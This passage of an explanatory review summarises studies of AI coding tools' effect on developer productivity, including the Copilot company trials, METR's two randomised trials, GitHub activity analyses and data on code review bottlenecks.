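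The AI tools of late 2024 now seem unlikely to make code much harder for the next developer to work with, at least in a small application, but a moderate penalty remains possible. Measuring long-run effects on large codebases requires other kinds of study. Code volume is worth watching because a handful of AI users in phase 1 let AI write thousands of lines. This made the average for AI users three times that of non-users, even though the median AI user added fewer lines than the median non-user (123 against 166).

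Repeating phase 2 with code written by coding agents would be expensive. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) compares how well agents build on human-written and agent-written code. It does not include human developers because the study would have needed to recruit a substantial number of them.

### What the developer learns

Developers who leave the coding to AI may also learn less from the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this at Anthropic with 52 developers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The developers had 35 minutes for two small tasks, and half had a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

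According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01). The gap was largest on debugging questions. Developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned.

The AI group learned less and saved very little time, averaging about 23 minutes against 25 for the group without AI (p = 0.39). Some AI users spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The comparison probably understates the time AI saved, though, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. In a pilot with 20 people, AI users had been clearly faster. Screen recordings showed that the people without AI were struggling with Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so Shen and Tamkin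 added syntax hints for the main study. Small differences in how researchers write a task can therefore change the measured gain from AI a great deal.

The average also hides large differences between ways of using the assistant:

| How developers used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
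| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Left all the code to it | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then left the code to it | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it debug or check the code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more interested in learning. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it does not measure how much either group would remember a month later.

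### Experiments with agents

Most of this evidence is about older tools. According to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), a study of Claude Code's use on GitHub, every productivity study it reviews in the economic literature, including the Copilot experiment, measured autocomplete or chat assistants.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Some students had Aider, an open-source agent that edits the user's files directly. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write the program themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, which was more than a year old when the study came out in July 2026.

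Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, and beginners did as well as experts. But the students with the agent scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on twelve questions about their own code. Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help, which few had expected. The students who had used the agent were not reliably better or worse at this. The researchers' analysis suggests that these students started with better code but understood it less well, and that the two effects cancelled out.

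This is compatible with the result from Borg and colleagues. Code written with AI can be about as easy for a newcomer to extend as other code, while the person who had AI write it loses the head start that authors normally have. A firm would then notice this loss mainly when it relies on the author to explain or repair the code. However, students building a small game are very different from a software team, and the experiment had no group working without AI, so it cannot measure how much time the agent saved.

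### Strengths and limits of fixed tasks

Fixed tasks avoid the main problem with counting commits or pull requests, because everyone produces the same thing and finishes by passing the same tests. When researchers assign the tool at random and nearly everyone completes the task, a difference in completion time is good evidence that the tool caused it. The Google trial comes closest to this, since 93 of its 96 engineers finished. The experiment by Peng and colleagues lost a quarter of its participants, and only about a third of the people whom Borg and colleagues assigned to a task completed it.

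Keeping the control group away from AI is getting harder. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. In the second pilot, about 25% still did, despite stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Balepur and colleagues gave their comparison group a limited chatbot partly for this reason. This cheating makes AI look less useful than it is, because some of the "no AI" times come from people who used AI.

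The tasks are also short and leave out design, review and later repairs, so a result like 21% or 56% applies only to coding, not to the whole job.

Testing the tools on new code probably overstates their benefit further. A simple web server is a standard exercise with many examples online for a model to learn from, and a developer writing one does not risk breaking other code. The Google task was more typical of paid work, and the estimated gain was less than half as large.

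Everyone in these experiments is also new to the project. In the RecipeFinder experiment, participants mentioned trouble setting up the project 25 times, and only one of those comments came from someone working with AI. AI seems to help people get started in unfamiliar code, but a developer who has worked on the same product for five years rarely needs that help. Trials on developers' own work are a better guide to how AI affects such developers.

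These experiments can also understate productivity gains. Participants get little time to learn the tools, sometimes only a one-minute video. And an experiment that times one person on one task can't measure the gain from running several agents at once, each on a different task.

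## Randomised trials in developers' normal work

Researchers can also run experiments in developers' normal work. They can give a tool to a random group of employees and count what everyone produces over the following months. Or they can have developers list their upcoming tasks, then randomly decide for each task whether the developer may use AI. The largest trials of the first kind tested autocomplete tools from 2022 and 2023. The best-known trials of the second kind tested chatbots and agents from 2025, and the first of these found that AI made developers slower.

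### Three company trials of autocomplete

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed three trials of GitHub Copilot that companies had run to decide whether to adopt it. Microsoft started in September 2022 with 1,746 developers, mostly in the United States. It randomised 616 of them individually and the other 1,130 by team, then emailed half of the developers an invitation to sign up and did not contact the other half. Accenture, a consulting firm, offered Copilot to 61% of 320 developers in Southeast Asia from July to December 2023, gave them a training session and asked their managers to encourage them to use it. The third company, an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer, invited all 3,054 of its developers in random order during September and October 2023, so the researchers could compare teams that already had the tool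 with teams still waiting for it. After some exclusions, such as people who had left, the three trials covered 4,867 developers.

At Microsoft, only 8.5% of invited developers signed up for Copilot in the first two weeks, and the share reached 42.5% only after two reminder emails in February 2023. Comparing everyone invited with everyone else would therefore understate Copilot's effect on those who used it. For example, if an invitation raises the share of users by 40 percentage points and the invited group completes 4% more pull requests, the extra users gained 4/0.4 = 10% on average, assuming the invitation does nothing for people who ignore it. Cui and colleagues used a version of this method, called an instrumental-variable estimate, that gives more weight to the weeks in which Copilot use differed most between the groups.

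Developers who used Copilot completed an estimated 26.08% more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. The intervals below are calculated from the standard errors.

| Company | Developers analysed | Change in pull requests | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | 316 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Manufacturer | 3,030 | +54% | −30% to +138% |
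| Combined | 4,867 | +26% | +6% to +46% |

The intervals are wide despite the thousands of participants because pull requests are rare and irregular. Microsoft's developers averaged 0.86 a week before the trial, with a standard deviation of 1.49, and in most weeks a developer completed none. At Accenture, where each change goes into a client's live system after several rounds of review, the average was 0.13. The groups also differed in Copilot use for only a short time. Microsoft ended its trial early, in April 2023, because the control group was asking for the tool, and at the manufacturer everyone had access after about six weeks. The combined figure weights each company by the precision of its estimate, so Microsoft accounts for about 64% of it and the manufacturer for only 6%, although the manufacturer had twice as many developers as Microsoft.

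The 26% is the estimated gain for developers who tried Copilot because they were invited to. The invitation itself had a much smaller effect. At Microsoft and Accenture, before the control groups got access, invited developers completed 4.7% more pull requests than the others (standard error 3.6 points), so the true effect could be zero. Cui and colleagues also ran a difference-in-differences analysis on the same data, comparing changes among adopters with changes among developers who had not yet adopted, and got 6.2%. They consider the experimental estimate more credible because people who choose to adopt a tool may differ from those who don't. But a true gain of about 8% would be consistent with both analyses.

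Amdahl's law is another reason to suspect that 26% is too high. If writing new code is 15% of the job, making it instant would raise total output by only 18%. To reach 26%, Copilot would have to help a lot with other work, such as debugging and writing tests. Otherwise, developers may have started to split their work into smaller pull requests. Cui and colleagues argue that pull request size stays fairly stable within a company because each company has its own conventions. That is reasonable for 2023, though nobody fixed the size in advance.

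### Layoffs, newcomers and an old tool

The Accenture trial in the table ran its full five months, but layoffs ended an earlier one. Accenture started the earlier trial in April 2023, laid off 19,000 employees that month, including 42% of the participants, and then abandoned the trial. Cui and colleagues analysed the 204 developers who remained, although Microsoft had not logged the control group's Copilot use until October. They estimate that Copilot cut pull requests by 39%, but the standard error is 37 percentage points, so the estimate is weak evidence. Including this trial lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

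Newer and more junior developers seem to have gained most, though only the Microsoft data include job level and time at the company. Developers with less than the median tenure, which was between two and four years, raised their output by 27–39%, depending on whether the researchers counted pull requests, commits or builds (attempts to compile the code). Those with longer tenure gained 8–13%. Junior developers gained 21–40% and senior developers 7–16%. None of these differences is statistically significant, but they are all in the same direction. Newer employees were also more likely to try Copilot (82% against 72%) and to keep using it.

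There is little evidence on whether the extra pull requests were as good as the others. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%. At Accenture, the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%, while the number of builds almost doubled. This may be because developers there were accepting suggestions and compiling to see whether they worked.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* appeared in *Management Science* in 2026 with the same 26.08% result, but all three trials tested the 2022 and 2023 versions of Copilot, which offered only autocomplete. Microsoft's trial began before ChatGPT was released. The result is good evidence about autocomplete but almost none about agents.

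Other field experiments disagree with one another. A trial from the Bank for International Settlements found that AI assistance raised lines of code by a little over half, but lines are a poor measure of output. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's developers, reports that some experiments that randomise access found no significant change in merged pull requests, while others found a significant rise. Wittig and colleagues' review concludes that AI assistants can support productivity, but that the evidence does not yet allow conclusions that hold in every context.

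### Tasks by coin flip

METR, a non-profit that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI systems, ran the most careful trial on developers' own tasks. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who help maintain large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The researchers paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it, and the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code.

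Each developer listed real issues that they wanted to work on, such as bugs and feature requests, and split up any that would take more than two hours. For every issue, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without. The researchers then tossed a simulated coin to decide whether AI was allowed. If it was, the developer could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. If it wasn't, they had to work without generative AI. In both cases, they recorded their screens, submitted the change for the project's usual review, made any corrections the reviewer asked for, and reported the total time taken. They completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and most of the work took place in February and March 2025.

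The researchers timed issues that developers had listed before randomisation, so developers could not appear more productive by writing longer code or splitting a change in two.

The issues where AI was allowed took 34% longer on average. But the coin had by chance given the AI group slightly harder issues, so the researchers adjusted for difficulty using the regression

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

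where T is the time an issue took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is everything else. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1. It came out at +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The forecast F makes the estimate more precise without biasing it, because developers made it before they knew the result of the coin flip.

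### Felt speed and measured speed

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. When the study was over, they thought it had cut their time by 20%. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, and they expected cuts of 39% and 38%. For an issue that takes an hour without AI, these figures mean:

| | Minutes with AI |
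|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 37 |
| Developers' forecast | 46 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 48 |
| Measured | 71 |

The developers knew how long they had worked, because they had reported the times themselves, so they probably misjudged how long the work would have taken by hand. Someone who spends 71 minutes on an issue and thinks AI saved 20% of the time must believe it would otherwise have taken 89 minutes, when the best estimate is 60.

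The developers misjudged the effect of AI, but they otherwise predicted fairly well which issues would take longer. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for issues with AI and 0.59 for those without.

The screen recordings suggest one reason that work with AI could seem faster than it is. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of video at a resolution of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, checking the AI's output, waiting and doing nothing visible. Some of this work is easier, and less tiring work could easily seem faster. One developer said that issues with AI felt like less effort, though another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor.

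When interpreting productivity surveys, this gap matters more than the slowdown. The slowdown was measured with one set of tools and projects, but even when the tools improve, developers will still judge their speed by imagining how long the work would otherwise have taken. The size of their error may well change, though, and a sample of 16 can't show how common it is.

### Why AI slowed them down

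Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other ten.

Familiarity is the best supported of the five. Developers rated their experience with each type of task in advance, and AI slowed them down more on those they knew well. It could help a lot where they were beginners. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks, scripts that run automatically at points such as a commit, estimated that the issue would have taken three hours longer without AI. This pattern fits the Microsoft result that long-serving developers gained less from autocomplete.

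The size and age of the projects probably mattered too. Developers complained that the AI edited unrelated parts of large files, and that finding and undoing these changes took time. But nearly all the projects were big and mature, so the trial could not reliably compare them with small ones. Experiments that deliberately vary code quality are a better test.

A closely related problem is unwritten knowledge about the project. A maintainer may know that an odd line of code has to stay because old users' data depend on it, even if nobody has written this down. The AI had no way to learn such things, and developers, one of whom compared it to a new contributor, found it hard to explain them all in a prompt.

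The AI was also unreliable by the standards of these projects. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to its code. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to use AI to solve an issue, then threw the code away and wrote it by hand.

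The fifth factor is the developers' optimism about AI. They could have stopped using it if they had noticed that it slowed them down, but they kept using it because they thought it was helping.

Some mundane explanations did not account for the slowdown. In 54 screen recordings of issues assigned to be done without AI, the researchers found three in which the developer had used it anyway. The slowdown was 25% when measured by the length of the recordings, against 24% by reported times on the same issues. Among developers who finished every issue they were randomly assigned, it was 21%. The developers mostly used the best models available at the time.

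Becker and colleagues could not determine whether AI led developers to do more than the issue required. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, which may reflect larger changes, longer code for the same change, or chance (p = 0.16). Those who said that their issues had grown because of AI were slowed down less than the rest, which is evidence against this growth as an explanation for the slowdown. All of these comparisons split up a small sample, and the researchers treat them as suggestive.

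### Learning curves and sample size

Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI tools, argued that the trial mostly measured people learning Cursor. More than half of the participants had never used it. About a quarter of all participants were faster with AI, and one of the fastest was also one of the most experienced with Cursor. If good results take months of practice, a trial that starts with a short training session will miss them.

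Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, replied that a learning curve does not explain why its result was different, because earlier studies had found speedups among people with no more experience. More than 90% of the participants already had reasonable experience with prompting, which reviewers had considered the important skill. He also pointed out that very experienced AI users might look faster with AI because they had become worse at working without it. But he accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, and that the trial could not measure them.

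The trial's data give the learning-curve theory little support. Leaving out each developer's first eight issues with AI makes no real difference to the result, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with Cursor. The one developer originally recorded as having more than 50 hours was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told the researchers that their own reported experience was wrong and should have been over 100 hours. AI had slowed that developer down. Counting both brings the estimate for experienced users to roughly zero, but two people are too few to settle the question.

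The small sample is a more serious weakness. The 246 issues came from only 16 people, whom the researchers found through their own networks and by contacting active contributors. The interval starts at only +2%, and treating the developers as well as the issues as random samples widens it somewhat. People who rely heavily on AI may also have declined to take part, since they would have had to work without AI on half of their issues. Becker and colleagues do not claim that their developers or projects represent most software development, and they note that their results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

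The AI tools of early 2025 seem not to have made this type of developer faster, and probably made them slower. Applying the 19% figure to a team building a new web app, or to the tools of 2026, would be a mistake.

### The second trial

By August 2025, many open-source developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and METR started a new trial with the same coin-flip design. METR (2026) reported the results in February 2026. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR paid developers $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first study.

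The ten returning developers took 18% less time on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval −38% to +9%), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero.

For the returning developers, this is a large change from the first trial's +19%. The two intervals overlap only between +2% and +9%, so some real improvement is likely. But only ten of the original 16 developers came back, and they may be the ones who least mind working without AI.

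METR considers these numbers an unreliable guide to how much AI now helps, and thinks they are probably too low. More developers than before refused to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Some did not complete tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one participant completed none of these. The lower pay probably made these problems worse.

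### How missing tasks bias the estimate

A hypothetical developer has ten tasks, each of which would take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them. The other three are ideal for an agent, which cuts them to half an hour each. She is unwilling to do those three by hand, so she doesn't submit them to the trial.

| | Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
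| Submitted | 7 | 14 | 12.6 | 10% |
| Withheld | 3 | 6 | 1.5 | 75% |
| All her work | 10 | 20 | 14.1 | about 30% |

The trial will report a saving of around 10%, which is right for the tasks it includes but only a third of the saving across all her work. Randomising more carefully or recruiting more people like her would not help, because the bias arises before randomisation.

Leaving out developers who refuse to take part skews a trial's result in the same way as leaving out tasks. Suppose AI saves 10% for 80 developers out of 100 and 50% for the other 20, so the average saving is 18%. If half of those 20 refuse to take part, the measured saving is about 14%, and if all of them refuse, it is 10%.

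Abandoned tasks cause a third problem, after tasks are randomly assigned. Suppose a developer submits ten one-hour tasks and ten three-hour tasks, half of each kind are assigned to AI, and AI cuts the time for every task by 20%. With AI, she averages 1.6 hours a task. Without it, she would average 2 hours if she finished every task, but she abandons two of the five long ones, and the tasks she finishes average 1.75 hours. The measured saving falls from 20% to about 9%. Adjusting for forecast difficulty, as in the first trial, would correct this simple case, but it can't correct for tasks that turn out harder than she forecast.

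In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the experiment's data and found an average speedup of 6%. The speedup was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. Developers could therefore predict the gains to some extent, and the tasks they held back probably did have larger gains. Even if a third of all tasks were missing and AI saved 25% on each of them, the overall saving would be only about 12%.

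Some of the missing tasks could also have far larger time savings than any in the data. One participant told METR that they avoided issues that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in 2. If AI saved 6% on nine ordinary two-hour tasks, adding one such issue would raise the total saving to 50%.

The true speedup may not be large. Developers in the first trial also believed that AI was saving them time, and they were wrong. Some people may refuse to work without AI because working with it is more pleasant, in which case the time savings on the missing tasks could be ordinary. METR also notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias. Task times were also hard to measure, because people who ran an agent often worked on something else while they waited and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken.

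### Tasks that nobody would have done before

The 20-hour issue is harder to interpret because the developer might never have done it without AI. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) separates three measures of the gain: how much faster people complete the tasks they did before AI, how much faster they complete the tasks they choose now, and how much more valuable their output is.

In the note's example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and writing pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI then doubles the speed of writing pull requests. The old day's work of four documents and four pull requests now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. If the engineer still spends four hours on each activity, they now produce four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken 12 hours before, a gain of 50%. The gain in value is between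 the two, depending on how well extra pull requests substitute for documents.

The three measures differ widely when the speedup is larger. If a pull request that used to take five hours now takes one, the gain is 67% on the old tasks and 200% on the new ones. The gain in value is 124% under a formula in which the engineer needs both kinds of output.

So a trial can also overstate the benefit of AI. When developers choose work that suits agents, the measured time saving moves towards the second kind of gain, which is larger than the gain in value. This may already be happening, since some participants in the second trial said that AI had led them to attempt different kinds of tasks. This effect raises the estimate while the withheld tasks lower it, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The ranking of the three measures also assumes that people know how much AI speeds up each task, and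 the first trial gives good reason to doubt that they do.

### What could replace the coin flip

METR listed several alternatives, each with a drawback. People might agree to work without AI for a few days in shorter, better-paid trials, but these wouldn't measure what they learn over months. Giving everyone the same fixed task prevents developers from choosing their tasks, but brings back the artificial assignments that the first trial was meant to avoid. Randomising whole developers, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing, stops them from withholding individual tasks, but needs many more participants for the same precision. More people would also refuse to take part, since those in the no-AI group would have to give up the tool completely.

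In its February 2026 progress report, METR says its new data suggest that recent models speed up developers' work materially, unlike the models of early 2025. METR bases this judgement partly on interviews with participants, and the trial itself gives only weak evidence for the size of the speedup.

METR has since relied more on other methods. Its list of research up to late August 2026 includes no redesigned trial, but it does include a survey (METR, 2026) in which technical workers reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. In November, METR used Anthropic's internal data to assess how much AI is speeding up research at the company. In early December 2026, the front page of METR's website still featured the early-2025 trial, whose participants used models that are now several generations old.

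## Activity records from developers and firms

METR's second trial had problems because many developers would no longer work without AI. Activity records avoid this problem. Version-control and project-tracking software records what each developer did and when, so researchers can follow thousands of people who adopted a tool in their normal work. But those people or their employers chose the tool, so researchers have to estimate what the developers would have produced without it.

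### Estimating an effect without a coin flip

Most of these studies use difference-in-differences, the comparison of changes that Cui and colleagues ran alongside their Copilot trials. In a hypothetical example, developers who each merge 10 pull requests a month start using an agent in June and merge 14 a month afterwards, while colleagues without the agent go from 8 to 9. The adopters gained four and their colleagues gained one, so the estimated effect is three pull requests a month, or 30% of the adopters' starting rate. The adopters' higher starting level doesn't by itself bias the estimate, because the method compares only changes. But the method assumes that the adopters would also have gained one pull request without the agent, which economists call the parallel trends assumption.

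An event study repeats this comparison for each week or month before and after adoption. If adopters were already pulling ahead before they had the tool, the assumption is probably false. If the two groups moved together until then, the assumption is more plausible, though something else may still have changed at the same time as adoption. Researchers can also match each adopter with a non-adopter who had a similar record beforehand.

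Developers often try a new tool when they begin a busy project. Their output then jumps for reasons unrelated to the tool, and their output in earlier weeks doesn't predict the jump. This activity bias makes the tool look better than it is. Non-adopters who quietly use another AI tool make it look worse, because the method subtracts their gains from the adopters' gains.

Another problem arises when people adopt AI at different times and the benefit grows with practice. Suppose early adopters have gone from 10 pull requests a month to 12, and reach 14 just as late adopters go from 10 to 12. Both groups gained 2 over that period, so comparing their gains gives an estimated effect of zero, although the late adopters' output rose 20%. Newer statistical methods therefore compare adopters only with people who have not adopted yet, but few such people remain once nearly everyone uses AI.

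### A hundred thousand developers on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues combined the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with Microsoft's confidential records of who used Copilot. They dated a developer's adoption of Claude Code to the first time the developer saved a change to a configuration file called CLAUDE.md. For Codex, they used the first pull request from a branch whose name began with the agent's prefix. For autocomplete, they used Copilot subscriptions that started in 2022, when autocomplete was the only AI tool included.

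They paired each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request at the same point one year earlier and had made a similar number of commits over the previous eleven weeks. Requiring both to be active at that point reduces activity bias. They went back a year because, by 2025, a developer with no visible AI use might be using it in private or losing interest in programming. However, anything else that changed between the two years can affect the estimate, such as better chatbots that the adopters would have used anyway.

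These are the estimated changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| | Autocomplete (2022) | Interactive agents (2025) | Autonomous agents (2025) | All three, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
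| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +30% |

The headline gains in commits of 40%, 140% and 180% are rounded running totals of the estimates in the commits row. Those estimates come from separate samples three years apart, so the researchers did not observe a 180% rise in any one group of developers.

The percentages are also averages over people, so a hobbyist counts as much as a full-time programmer. The least active quarter of agent adopters, who had been making 0.4 commits a week, raised their commits by 217%, while the most active quarter, who had been making about 21 a week, raised theirs by 62%. Weighting the four groups by their earlier output gives a rise of roughly 70% in total commits, compared with 109% for the average developer.

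The release figures cover only about 14,000 of the 121,000 agent adoptions. A percentage change needs a starting level above zero, so the researchers dropped everyone who had not published a release in the eleven weeks before adoption. This excluded anyone who published a first release because of AI. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code adopters, but by only 1% from interactive use of Copilot and 0.2% from interactive use of Codex. Most of the rest of the pooled 20% must come from people who adopted GitHub's autonomous agent, who make up about half of the sample. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether Claude Code is the better tool or has more skilled users.

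Human bottlenecks may not fully explain why the gain in releases was smaller than the gain in lines of code. Agents tend to write wordy code, which inflates lines and perhaps files. The researchers accept this, but point out that wordiness does not add commits, pull requests or releases. They also found that the average commit did not get shorter, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Releases rose gradually instead of jumping at adoption, which fits a delay between writing and publishing code, so 30 weeks may be too short to capture the full gain.

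### Tools without AI as a check

To see how much of the gain was activity bias, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (software that packages a program with everything it needs to run). New users of each were much more active for a few weeks. The effect on commits then fell to 14% for GitHub Pro and 23% for Docker. The researchers interpret the GitHub Pro result as no lasting effect, but Docker may really make developers faster.

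Both figures are far below the 109% for interactive agents, so activity bias can explain only a small part of that gain. The 36% for autocomplete is less certain, because subtracting Docker's 23% would leave only 13%. Demirer and colleagues consider the 36% consistent with the randomised company trials of Copilot, but the 26% gain in those trials was in pull requests, for which Demirer and colleagues estimate 11%. The trials were so imprecise that a gain of around 10% in pull requests would fit both studies.

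The researchers also checked how much they miss by observing only public code. From public traces, they could identify 24% of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agent in November 2025, and the traces included 73% of those people's use of it. The data therefore describe developers who work mostly in public fairly well, but leave out the other users, many of whom presumably write company code.

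### Where the 0.25 comes from

Demirer and colleagues estimated their elasticity of substitution from autocomplete alone, because autocomplete directly affects only the writing of lines. They took the 228% rise in lines as given and applied their production formula five times, once for each higher layer. They then searched for the elasticity σ and the weight θ on material from the layer below that came closest to the five measured gains. A low θ makes gains shrink faster throughout, while a low σ concentrates the loss in the first layers. With the rounded best-fit values, 0.25 for σ and 0.75 for θ, the formula gives:

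| | Measured | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Files | +51% | +54% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% |
| Projects | +14% | +13% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% |

A model with two adjustable numbers will often fit five points this well. The elasticity estimate also depends heavily on the drop in gains from lines to files, which is where wordy code distorts the data most. If useful code only doubled and the rest of the 228% increase was padding, an elasticity of 1 with a weight of about 0.62 would fit the higher layers as well as the published values do, and there would be no limit on what extra code can add. The fall in gains between code and releases is therefore much better established than the elasticity of 0.25.

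### More apps, but no more use

To see whether developers were shipping more software, Demirer and colleagues tracked new products in four marketplaces up to the spring of 2026. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, though this growth began before agents arrived. New apps on Google Play had been falling for years, reached 42,000 a month in January 2025 and then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no increase.

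For the Apple, Google and Chrome marketplaces, the researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals stayed flat at Apple and Google and continued to fall at Chrome. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Among Chrome extensions, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

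Demirer and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the extra apps brought consumers no measurable benefit, not even a better choice of niche products. If Apple's monthly count doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share that reached ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number of apps that found a small audience would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. Some of those may suit their users better than what they had before, and total ratings would not show it. The figures do rule out a large number of new hits, however.

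The researchers offer two explanations, which they can't distinguish between with their data. The extra apps may be worse, because AI speeds up coding more than testing, polishing and finding out what people want. Or they may be just as good but go unnoticed, because people have limited time and app stores can feature only so many products. Neither explanation would apply in the same way to software a company builds for its own staff or for customers under contract.

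### Finished work inside firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) follows software inside companies from the first line of code to the finished task. Its data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineering teams' work, and cover about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The events include commits, meetings and progress on tasks in Jira, a program teams use to list and track their work. Jellyfish checked the manuscript only for confidential information.

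In a post for Jellyfish, Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI assistants early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. They dated adoption from a firm's first use of a business licence for Copilot or Cursor. The comparison would mislead if firms that were about to expand also hurried their purchases. Chen and Stratton argue that the time a firm takes to complete security checks, legal approval and small pilots has little to do with how fast it is growing.

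| Change after the firm adopts | AI assistants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Tasks and projects finished in Jira | small, not significant | small, not significant, at most +12% |

After agents arrived, firms wrote 30% more code but finished at most 12% more tasks and projects. The 12% is the upper end of the range that the data allow, and the estimate itself is lower. Tasks might also have become larger, so Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each task. The average predicted length did not change.

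Jira records measure output imperfectly. Managers decide how much work to list, and engineers may use the time they save on small repairs or internal tools that nobody records there. But a Jira task normally counts as resolved only when the code is in use, so a resolved task is a better sign of shipped software than a pull request.

### When reviewers can't keep up

Chen and Stratton trace much of the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revisions.

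This can cancel out a gain in coding. For example, a team might open 40 pull requests a week, each taking an hour to review, and have 44 hours a week for reviewing, which is enough to keep up. With agents, the team opens 23% more pull requests, or about 49 a week, and each review takes 10% longer because the code is less familiar. Reviewing everything would now take 54 hours. In the 44 hours available, the reviewers still get through only 40 pull requests, so the backlog grows by about nine a week.

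The team can respond by spending more hours on review, writing less code, or reviewing less carefully. The first option uses up time that the agents saved. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* proposes the term "supervisory engineering work" for the growing part of the job that consists of directing an AI, judging its output and correcting its mistakes.

The company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a mid-sized business software firm, mostly chose to have people review less. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year, and the firm set no limit on spending for AI tools. By April 2026, the average active developer opened 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. Total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half, so the number per reviewer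 doubled.

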